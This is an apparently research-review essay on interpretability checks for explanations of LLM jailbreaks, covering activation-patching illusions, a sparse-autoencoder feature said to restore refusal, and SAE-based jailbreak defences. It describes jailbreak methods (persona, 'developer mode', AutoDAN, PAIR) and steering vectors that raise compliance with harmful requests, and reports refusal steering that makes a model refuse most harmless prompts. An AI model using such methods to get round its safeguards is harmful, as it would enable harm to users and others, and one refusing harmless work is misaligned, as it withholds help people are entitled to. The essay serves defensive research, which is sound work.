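Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on refused requests and (−1, 0) on jailbreaks, and later layers use only the second number. Since that number is always 0, the component plays no part in refusal. Copying the whole activation from a refused request into a jailbreak changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which doesn't change the output. But patching only along (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) to the jailbreak's activation and gives (0, 1). The output then changes because the second number is 1, a value it never has on any prompt.

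*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a direction "causally disconnected" if the model's activations along it differ between the prompts but have no effect on the output, and "dormant" if changing the activations along it could affect the output but they never differ between the prompts. A direction that combines the two seems both to differ between the prompts and to affect the output. A researcher could easily mistake it for a concept the model uses, when the patch has in fact activated a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

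They found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that certain attention heads pass on which name came first, and that the feedforward component of layer 8 contributes very little. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. They trained one direction inside that feedforward component and another in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

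| What the patch copies | Feedforward component | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward component, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and copying everything made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Every part of the residual stream is connected to at least one later attention head, so the team instead removed the part not used by the three heads mainly responsible for retrieving the name. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect in the feedforward component after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the component has learned.

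*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these effects illusions. It discusses a small network that Makelov and colleagues use as an illustration. An input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the full direction from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Without the disconnected part, the output rises only to 1.8, so a test that removes this part would reject the correct direction.

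Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the feedforward component switched the answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the log-odds by nearly half is significant even if the answer rarely changes.

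The two groups disagree less about what happens in the network than about what to call it. Wu and colleagues seem right to regard these effects as facts about the network's structure. But an explanation of a jailbreak has to describe what the model did on that prompt, and a pathway that is inactive until someone patches it did not contribute to that behavior.

LOCA patches the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely because everything earlier layers compute at a token must pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the same argument to defend its patches. It adds that its subspaces are nearly independent, so values from different prompts can be combined without producing unnatural activations, and that they were not chosen to maximise the effect of patching. Neither point applies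 to LOCA, which selects SAE directions by their predicted effect. Copying the whole activation at the same token would help detect a dormant pathway. If the full copy has no effect but the patch along one direction restores refusal, the label probably doesn't describe anything the model was using there. Researchers can also check whether the strengths in the patched activation occur on ordinary prompts.

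### Parasite features

Dormant pathways require one direction that the model doesn't use and another that is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem can arise when the model ordinarily uses both directions. A parasite feature combines a direction that sorts inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

They introduce the idea with a thought experiment about a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A researcher then patches along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for number. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can change "is" to "are". This result wrongly suggests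 that the model uses gender to choose the verb form.

Sutter and colleagues trained an intervention on Pythia-1B to make this false rule appear true. They used DAS with a slightly more flexible family of transformations than usual, and the intervention strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. Their next example is a rule that a researcher might actually believe. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, and a published benchmark suggests that models do this with a "carry the one" variable. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry but adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The usual form of DAS couldn't find such a variable, but the more flexible form did.

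The learned intervention acted on a two-dimensional plane in the model's activations. To find out why it worked, the team moved activations to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. Prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. When the team repeated this for number agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produced plural verbs. Removing the addition plane from the activations lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Almost half of all two-digit sums involve a carry, so if the model used this plane to represent the carry, removing it should have lowered accuracy far more.

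Sutter and colleagues also prove that linear transformations can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction sorts the prompts, another steers the model, and the prompts are separated clearly enough. They suggest that an SAE could merge two such directions into one feature, but did not test this. For jailbreaks, a parasite might sort prompts by length or format and also push the model towards refusal. Its label could accurately describe how it sorts prompts without explaining why it pushes the model towards refusal.

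Their mapping experiment suggests a way to check. A researcher can vary the strength along the patched direction and find the point where the model switches between complying and refusing. If the labelled concept normally determines whether the model refuses, ordinary refused and answered prompts should fall on opposite sides of that point. If they all fall on the same side, the direction may distinguish the prompts without determining the response. This isn't conclusive, because a real concept that is only one of several influences could produce the same pattern.

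### When a part has more effect than the whole

A search for effective directions can also exaggerate the size of an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares intervening on learned directions with copying the whole activation, which involves no learning. Intervening on the learned directions often changes the output more. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole activation.

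For small changes, the effect of patching along a unit direction d is approximately

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(\Delta \cdot d)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two activations, and w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The effects of copying along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. So copying along one direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

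Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of about −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than copying everything because it also changes the second coordinate, where the two prompts don't differ. Setting w to (0, 1) gives another example of the dormant pathway, where copying everything has no effect but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

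Tanyel and Ayvaz tested learned directions in 14 models. In one example, where Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, patching along the learned direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire review. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. In earlier layers, learned directions sometimes had an effect where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly because they changed the model's attention.

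LOCA ranks its directions by the same product, with the KL divergence as the output, although it doesn't train them. This ranking favours directions that lie between the gradient and the difference over those that best capture how the prompts differ. The fixed dictionary and the KL divergence, which cannot fall below zero, both limit this bias. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not study LOCA, so the size of the bias is unknown.

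Still, the drop in KL divergence after a patch doesn't measure how much of the refusal is due to the labelled concept. A useful comparison would be the drop from copying the whole activation at the same token, after the same earlier patches. If patching one direction restores far more of the refusal than copying the whole activation does, part of the patch's effect comes from leaving out the rest of the activation.

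### Overlap with the refusal direction

A patch may also restore refusal because it points partly along the refusal direction, whatever else it represents. If the cosine between a feature's direction and the refusal direction is 0.3, adding 0.70 along the feature's direction also adds 0.21 along the refusal direction.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, examined steering vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate. They built each vector by comparing activations on multiple-choice answers that did and did not show the trait. They then steered six chat models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, with these vectors as the models responded to harmful requests.

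The concept a vector represented was a poor guide to its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models more compliant, as one might expect. Other results were harder to explain. Models refused more often when steered towards coordination with other AIs or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, and the latter also made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests. Someone who saw only the restored refusals might try to explain why opposing LGBTQ rights would make a model more careful about harm.

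The cosine with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For one type of jailbreak, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, though only 2% in the smallest. But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so most of the effect must have come from the rest of the vector.

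They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may regenerate the removed part. The cosine could also reflect some other property that the effective vectors share. This is hard to rule out because the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. Overlap with a single refusal direction is a good warning sign, but it doesn't fully explain why the vectors work.

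Changing a model along a direction with no special relation to refusal might still affect refusal by disturbing the model. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering along random directions, or along SAE features with harmless meanings, can shift how readily models refuse. Yeo and colleagues found that their chosen features changed refusal far more than random sets did, so not every effect is suspect. But when a model is already close to refusing, a small change can be enough to make it refuse. Feature #30002 was patched in such a state, after four other changes had moved the model most of the way to refusing.

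If the patch works through general disturbance, other changes of the same size at the same token should restore refusal about as often. If it works because it overlaps with the refusal direction, removing the part of the patch that lies along that direction should shrink or eliminate the effect. The removal has to be done at the patched layer. A rise along the refusal direction in later layers would not count against the label, because a real harm concept should also cause one.

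Behaviour other than refusal can give better evidence about whether the label is right. Zhao and colleagues, for example, asked models whether a request was harmful. A patch that weakens a "harmless" concept should affect the model's answer to that question. If it changes only whether the model complies, the label is probably wrong.

### When a real cause seems to do nothing

The explanations so far account for wrong labels that look right. Changing a correctly labelled feature can also appear to have no effect, which makes the label look wrong.

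An intervention on one component can fail because the signal is spread over several. Wu and colleagues trained directions in the attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8, using the task with Mary and John. Patching along a direction in any single head never produced the intended answer, so someone who tested each head separately would have concluded that none of them mattered. But patching the two most important heads together succeeded in less than 20% of cases, and patching along a direction in the combined output of all the heads succeeded in about 48%.

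Compensation is different, because the backup becomes active only after the intervention. Suppose a model refuses when a signal reaches 2, and feature A normally contributes 2. A later component adds whatever is missing, which is normally nothing. If a researcher ablates A, the later component contributes 2 and the model still refuses. Ablating only the later component changes nothing either, because it was adding nothing. The researcher can see A's role only by ablating both, or by ablating A while holding the later component at its normal value of 0.

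Makelov and colleagues cite evidence from McGrath and colleagues (2023) that large language models have such backup behaviour. Backup behaviour is also why Sutter and colleagues treat their ablation result for addition as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane they found. The geometry of the plane supports the same conclusion without depending on an ablation.

Researchers can test for compensation in jailbreaks too by holding later components fixed. If the labelled feature matters and later layers make up for its loss, ablating it should have a clear effect once those layers are frozen. If the ablation still has no effect, compensation by the frozen components cannot be the reason, although a second copy of the signal elsewhere could explain the result. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a limited version of this approach when they froze the attention patterns after a patch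 to measure how much of the patch's effect passed through them.

Without such a test, researchers could attribute any failed ablation to compensation, and the label would become as hard to refute as Sofia's prediction about A and B. Wagle and colleagues mention compensation as a possible reason for their four failures. But they did not hold later features fixed, so their results cannot distinguish a real cause that later features compensated for from a feature that never mattered.

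## Which tests can confirm or overturn an uncertain label?

The evidence about feature #30002 comes from one patch in one jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja raised the strength along its direction and the model refused, although there was no reason to expect that from the label "harmless questions". The label could be wrong, the patch could have worked through a side effect, or a search through millions of candidates could have found a direction that happened to work. The tests below address different possibilities, and most need little computing.

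| Test | Status for #30002 | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|
| Read the feature over its whole firing range, on chats and jailbreaks | proposal | labelling from several bands of strength |
| Check whether it fires at the patched token | proposal | audit of toy SAEs and one GPT-2 SAE |
| Predict its firing and its effect on new prompts | proposal | ablation tests in small models |
| Compare it with matched controls | proposal | the same ablation tests |
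| Repeat the search with random dictionaries | proposal | random networks as controls for other methods |
| Run every subset of the five patches | 6 of 32 runs reported | a worked example with two pathways |
| Read whole replies | proposal | 50 jailbreaks, after 20 patches each |
| Repeat the search with another SAE | proposal | comparisons of features between SAEs |

### Where the feature fires

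A label based on a feature's strongest examples describes only the top of the feature's range. To cover the rest, researchers could record the value of feature #30002 at the end-of-turn marker on a few thousand prompts, including harmless questions, harmful questions, harmless role-plays and jailbreaks. They would sort the prompts into bands by value, from zero to the highest, and read some from each band before looking at the existing label. If only the top band consists of harmless questions and the firearms jailbreak falls in a mixed band near the bottom, the label is little help in explaining this jailbreak.

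Researchers should also check whether the feature fires at the patched marker. The reported rise of 0.70 could be from 0.2 to 0.9, or from −0.9 to −0.2. In the second case, the feature probably fired in neither prompt, and the patch weakened whatever the model represents at the opposite end of the direction. A label based on texts that make the feature fire would then describe the wrong end.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a similar result in a toy model trained to compress 32 artificial concepts into 8 numbers. Bal trained SAEs on those numbers. The toy model represented 22 of the concepts well, and for each of these, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction and checked whether it fired when the concept was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired in 500 samples, compared with 2 in a good SAE. Bal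 calls the matches that never fired "causally inert", because ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing.

The abstract gives the first result as up to 77% of the features that pass a standard similarity threshold (a cosine of at least 0.90), which seems to be a mistake. The paper puts the poor SAE's pass rate at 0.11, or two or three features out of 22, so most of the 17 cannot have passed. The figures from a later run with stricter control of randomness are more useful. In that run, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor SAE never fired, and neither did 2 of the 22 that passed in the good one. Bal also tested 83 hand-written concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven never fired.

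The two inert matches in the good SAE arose because the toy model had stored two concepts in opposite directions and the SAE used a single feature for both. The SAE's encoder lets only positive values through, so the feature fired for only one of the concepts, and ablating it had no effect on the other. But when Bal pushed the activation along the feature's direction with the sign reversed, the output for that other concept rose about 200 to 300 times as much as the remaining outputs moved on average. A direction can therefore strongly affect a concept for which its feature never fires.

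Checking whether a feature fires takes one run per prompt. It can show that a label doesn't apply to a prompt, but it cannot confirm the label, because the feature may also fire on many unrelated prompts. Bal's rates come from very small models, with one training run per SAE in the later version, so they can't be used to estimate how many features in Llama's SAE are inert.

### Two predictions on new prompts

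Before running anything else, researchers should turn the label into two predictions, one about when the feature fires and one about what happens when they change it. For #30002, the obvious rival label is "end of a short, direct question". Four kinds of new prompt separate the two:

| New prompt | If it means "harmless question" | If it means "end of a short, direct question" |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless question | fires | fires |
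| Short harmful question | silent | fires |
| Role-play with a harmless request | fires | silent |
| Role-play with a harmful request | silent | silent |

The labels also imply different effects of adding 0.70 at the end-of-turn marker. This half of a label can be wrong even if the other half is right, and vice versa. If the direction represents harmlessness, the model should refuse less often and should be less likely to answer yes when asked whether a request could cause harm, the question Zhao and colleagues used. If the direction marks a short question, the answer about harm should stay the same, but the model might drop out of a role-play more easily, even one about cooking.

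*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports how often both halves hold for features with strong activation evidence. The team trained four SAEs on two small Pythia models, using separate portions of text to train the SAEs, choose a concept for each feature and test its effect. A feature's concept was the next word, or piece of a word, whose frequency increased by the largest factor when the feature fired. This factor is called enrichment. If a word normally makes up 0.1% of next words but 2% when the feature fires, its enrichment is 20. The team accepted concepts with an enrichment above 4.

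They first tested this rule on 16 meaningless features, including random directions, real directions with their numbers shuffled, and features that almost never fire. It rejected all 16. They concede that this was an easy test. The closest imitation, a real feature's direction with noise added, had an enrichment of at most 1.2, while the original features had 137 to 187.

They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, ablated them one at a time on the third part of the text, and computed

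$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here ΔL_C is the rise in prediction error where the concept was the correct next word, ΔL_¬C is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If the error rises by 0.30 on the concept and 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.5. The team counted a feature as supported if S was above 1.96 and the error on its concept had risen. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed.

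So even very strong activation evidence predicted this effect less than half the time. But a second test supported the labels of some of the remaining 55%. When the team switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65% made their concept more likely. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests, so ablation alone would have missed the support for a quarter of the features.

Another 191 features dropped out because their concept was too rare in the test text. For 118 of these, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and nowhere in the test text. Counting all the dropped features as unsupported would lower the 45% to 31%. New prompts for #30002 need the same care because AutoDAN jailbreaks share a lot of wording, so a label that works on twenty of them may only describe their template. Holding out whole jailbreak methods would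 be better than holding out single prompts.

### Matched and positive controls

Ablating any active feature can disturb a model's predictions, so the 45% has to be compared with the rate for control features. For each feature, the team chose up to three controls from the same SAE that fired about as often and as strongly but had other concepts, and tested them on the original feature's concept. Only 0.5% of the controls passed, a difference of about 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29 to 58). The enriched features therefore affected their concepts far more often than similarly active features did.

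Before the first run, the team chose its main comparison and a condition for withdrawing the claim. That run gave 46% against 7%. The team then changed several parts of the method, including its definition of a concept, before producing the published figures. Those figures are close enough to the first run's that the changes probably didn't create the effect, but only the first run followed a plan made in advance.

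For #30002, a matched control would raise another feature by 0.70 at the same marker, after the same four patches. The best candidates are features that also fire on end-of-turn markers, about as often and as strongly, but whose examples are unrelated to harmlessness. If many of them also restore refusal, the marker probably matters more than the harmless question. Random directions are a much weaker control because they barely overlap with the refusal direction. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/64, and a step of 0.70 along one of them would shift the strength along the refusal direction by only about 0.01.

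A positive control, an intervention that should have the effect, guards against the opposite mistake. If the test misses it, a negative result for the feature of interest is uninformative. The Pythia team used the direction that most directly raises the score of the concept's word. Their test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model but only 7% in one layer of the larger model, where ablating the direction usually harmed other predictions more than those of the concept. For the question about harm, researchers could use Zhao and colleagues' harm direction as the positive control, after checking that adding it changes the model's answers on plain requests.

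### Choosing the best of 88 million

Comparing #30002 with 99 other features on the same jailbreak would still be unfair, because LOCA chose it for its predicted effect from that jailbreak's roughly 88 million combinations of token and feature. Even if all the effects were random draws from one distribution, the largest of 88 million would exceed all 99 fresh draws more than 99.999% of the time.

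*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous case of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

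LOCA's result differs from the salmon's in one important way. The signals in the scan were noise, whereas patching #30002 really did change the model's output. Selection casts doubt on the explanation instead. With so many directions to choose from, a search might find an effective set of patches even if the dictionary had nothing to do with the model's concepts. A fair control therefore has to repeat the whole search:

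1. Replace the SAE's 131,072 decoder directions with random ones.
2. Run LOCA on the same jailbreak and record the KL divergence after five patches, which was 0.40 with the real dictionary.
3. Do this for 99 random dictionaries.
4. Count how many reach 0.40 or lower.

At 7 seconds per search, this would take about 12 minutes. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the real dictionary were no better than a random one, is

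$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

If the real dictionary beats all 99 random controls, p is 1/100 = 0.01, because if it were no different from the controls, each of the 100 dictionaries would be equally likely to come first. If four controls do at least as well as the real dictionary, p is 5/100 = 0.05.

The calculation holds only if researchers choose the jailbreak and the measure before they see the results. If they try 20 jailbreaks and report the best one, the chance that at least one reaches p = 0.01 by luck is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Kumar and Ahuja picked the firearms example as a case study, so new jailbreaks would make a better test. Researchers can also use new jailbreaks to test #30002 itself, by keeping the feature, the token and the size of the change fixed and comparing the effect with those of 99 matched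 features. If #30002 had a larger effect than all 99, that would give p = 0.01 without a new search, because nobody chose #30002 using those prompts.

The choice of random control matters too. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" mostly uses copies of a language model with random weights. That wouldn't work for LOCA, since a random network doesn't refuse anything. The paper also suggests random rotations. Rotating the whole SAE dictionary would preserve the angles between its features but break their connection to the model, which makes it a stricter control than unrelated directions. An SAE trained with fixed random decoder directions would be stricter still.

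A baseline that is too weak can make almost any result look significant. In the paper, simple classifiers called probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than guessing. But no layer's result was distinguishable from that of the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the words and remained after passing through random layers.

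If the SAE outperformed random dictionaries, that would show that its directions are unusually good for restoring refusal in this jailbreak, but not that #30002 stands for harmless questions, because shuffling all the labels would not change the result.

### Screening many features at once

A researcher might instead start with hundreds of features and ask which are related to harmfulness. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 25 false discoveries among 500 unrelated features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, artificial decoys that imitate the features, to limit the share of false discoveries.

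Each feature gets a decoy that is correlated with the other features in the same way, but that the computer generates without looking at the property of interest. A regression then predicts this property from all the features and decoys together. The score W of a feature is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its decoy's. An unrelated feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

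$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le q$$

where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept. If 50 features score at least t and 3 score −t or less, the ratio is 4/50 = 0.08, which is low enough for q = 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to the sentiment of film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed at q = 0.1. The method limits how many of the selected features are false, but not how many real ones it misses, so the paper's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The limit holds only on average over repetitions, and only if the decoys, which are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, imitate the features well. They may not, because SAE features are zero most of the time and, in most SAEs, never negative.

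Researchers could use knockoffs to test whether #30002 still helps to predict harmlessness when features that track a prompt's length and format are included. This would be a better test of its firing than a simple correlation. However, a screen of the most active features might leave #30002 out, and the result would not show whether #30002 affects refusal, because the method measures association and involves no intervention.

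### All 32 combinations of the five patches

Statistical controls don't help when several explanations fit equally well. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output correct, because the other is enough. A search for the smallest explanation could therefore return A or B, and the data would give no reason to prefer one. A more informative test is to set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which would not happen if only B mattered. Repeating the test for B shows that the network uses both.

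LOCA's five patches may also be only one of several explanations. The patches can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and Kumar and Ahuja's run covers six: the unpatched jailbreak and the state after each patch was added. The model refused only with all five patches. This shows that #30002, the last patch, is necessary once the other four are in place, but not whether all of those four are necessary. The other 26 combinations would be easy to interpret, because each patch copies a fixed value from the original request to a different token, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the final activations.

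Sixteen pairs of combinations differ only in whether they include #30002. Measuring the change in the log-odds of refusal in each pair would show how much its effect depends on the other patches:

- If #30002 raises the odds in all 16 pairs, it promotes refusal in this jailbreak regardless of the others, and "harmless" looks like a poor description of its effect.
- If it lowers the odds on its own and raises them only after other patches, the label may be right about what the direction normally does, and the combination needs explaining.
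- If it works only together with one other patch, the two should share a description.

Researchers could also run LOCA again with #30002 excluded. If it finds a different fifth patch that works about as well, #30002 is one of several features that can complete the intervention. The subset tests can't show this because they use only the patches LOCA already chose. Both tests narrow down the effect that the label has to explain, but neither checks the label directly.

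### Whole replies

So far, "refusal" in the firearms example refers only to the reply's first word, so researchers should generate the full reply for each combination that appears to refuse. Kumar and Ahuja generated up to 512 tokens when they built their dataset, and a person could read 32 replies of that length. They noticed that the automatic grader sometimes classifies successful jailbreaks as harmless, so a study that relied on the grader alone could count a successful jailbreak as a restored refusal.

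The most important comparison is between the replies after four and five patches. If the reply after four already refuses following a few words of role-play, #30002 mostly changed the opening. If the reply after five begins with "I" and then gives the instructions, there is no restored refusal for the label to explain. A full refusal after five would confirm the effect but not the label, because the model could refuse for many reasons. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that later versions of LOCA could compare the first several tokens of the replies instead of one, which would make the search less likely to mistake a changed opening for a refusal.

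### A second dictionary

The last test is to repeat the search with a different SAE. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B. They cover four places in each of the 32 layers, in two dictionary sizes (about 32,000 and 128,000 features). Two of them apply to the residual stream after layer 3, where Kumar and Ahuja made their five patches.

Researchers could first search each new dictionary for a feature whose direction is close to that of #30002, and read its examples without seeing the old label. They could then run LOCA with the new dictionaries and check whether it patches the end-of-turn marker again, and whether it changes the marker in a similar direction. If both the direction and the examples were similar, #30002 would be unlikely to be an accident of one training run. If LOCA patched the same marker but changed it in an unrelated direction, the token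 would be a more reliable part of the explanation than the concept.

A failure to find a counterpart would be harder to interpret. The Llama Scope SAEs were trained on the base model, and end-of-turn markers are probably rare in the text they learned from, so they could lack a feature for harmless chat questions even if the chat model uses one. Training a new SAE on the same chat data with a different seed would remove this ambiguity, but it would take much more compute. Even if a counterpart has the same label, the label could be wrong, because two SAEs trained on similar text can both learn a feature for the end of a short question, and two labellers can both call it "harmless questions".

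## Is a feature without a clear label still useful?

Suppose researchers run all these tests on feature #30002 and still can't say what it means. Some people would say an intervention that reliably restores refusal is useful whatever its features represent. Others argue that without a tested meaning, nobody can predict when the intervention will fail, so it is neither an explanation nor a safe control.

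### A defence that ignores labels

The best evidence for the first view is CC-Delta, a defence that chooses SAE features with a statistical test and never consults their labels. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, built it from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is a harmful request, and the other is the same request wrapped in jailbreak text. The method has five steps:

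1. Find the request's tokens inside the jailbreak, and average each feature's value over those tokens in both prompts.
2. Subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
3. Discard features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since such changes probably reflect a shared template.
4. Keep features whose median difference is reliably above or below zero, after correcting for the number of features tested.
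5. Rank them by the size of the median difference relative to its spread, and select the top ones.

While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts each selected feature back towards its value on plain requests, by the same amount at every ordinary token. Because the decoder simply adds up directions, this is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation h:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sum_{f} \Delta_f d_f$$

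The sum runs over the selected features, where Δ_f is a feature's average difference, d_f is its decoder direction, and α sets the strength. For example, two features with differences of 2 and 1 and directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give the vector (1, 0.5) when α = 0.5. Developers need the SAE only to find this vector, and can then add it whether or not any of the features fires.

Assogba and colleagues trained CC-Delta on five attacks that wrap the request, such as personas and "developer mode" prompts. They tested it on these and on seven others, six of which rewrite the request. They also tested it on PAIR, an attack in which a language model refines the prompt in up to twenty turns. They mainly compared it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages whole activations over similar pairs and uses no SAE.

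The table covers the twelve attacks other than PAIR. A higher safety score means two automatic graders found less usable harmful content in the replies. CC-Delta and CAA each use the settings that gave the highest safety score without lowering general knowledge, instruction following or fluency by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | CAA | Safety reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
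| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta beat CAA in all four models, though barely in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, a simple reminder did better than either and caused no measurable losses. CC-Delta's advantage over CAA was larger against PAIR. When the team allowed losses of up to 25 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67, while CAA raised it only to 18. In Gemma-2-9B, CC-Delta raised the score from 19 to 34, and CAA raised it to 22. With no limit on losses, CC-Delta brought Llama's safety on the main attacks to 99.3, but its fluency fell to zero, and the safety measure counts gibberish as safe.

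The labels of the selected features explain very little. In Llama, the top feature's label is about laws on free speech and assembly, which seems relevant. Others in the top 25 have labels about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes, and Neuronpedia has no activating texts for four of them. All 25 features activated more weakly in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests. Assogba and colleagues say that interpreting individual features as explanations "remains quite challenging".

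They nevertheless conclude from the results on unseen attacks that the features are tied to how jailbreaks work and not to surface formatting. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, disagree. They measure how strongly each earlier token influences a feature, scale the influences to add up to 1, and compute their entropy. The result is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens share it equally. By this measure, most of the effective CC-Delta features depend on little context, and Lin and colleagues describe them as position markers that do not recognise harmful intent. In tests that paired a feature that depends on context with one driven by single tokens, the measure ranked the two correctly only 73% to 84% of the time.

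Features that mark position can still be useful in a safeguard, because CC-Delta adds the same vector at every token. Once the method has selected the features, what they respond to no longer affects the intervention. The audit is therefore evidence against any explanation in which these features detect harm, but it doesn't change the measured safety gains.

### What the refusal rate leaves out

Those gains are worth having only if the model remains useful. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the features that were active while the model refused one harmful request, held each at a high value, and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals on 250 other prompts. They then compared two settings of this feature with a system prompt,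 a standing instruction to consider safety before replying.

| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

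At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all harmful prompts but also two thirds of the harmless ones, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, was close to what guessing would produce. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. Instead, the model chose option C far more often than any other. In multi-turn jailbreaks, holding the feature at 12 lowered the average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%, but the system prompt lowered it to 29.4% with little loss of accuracy.

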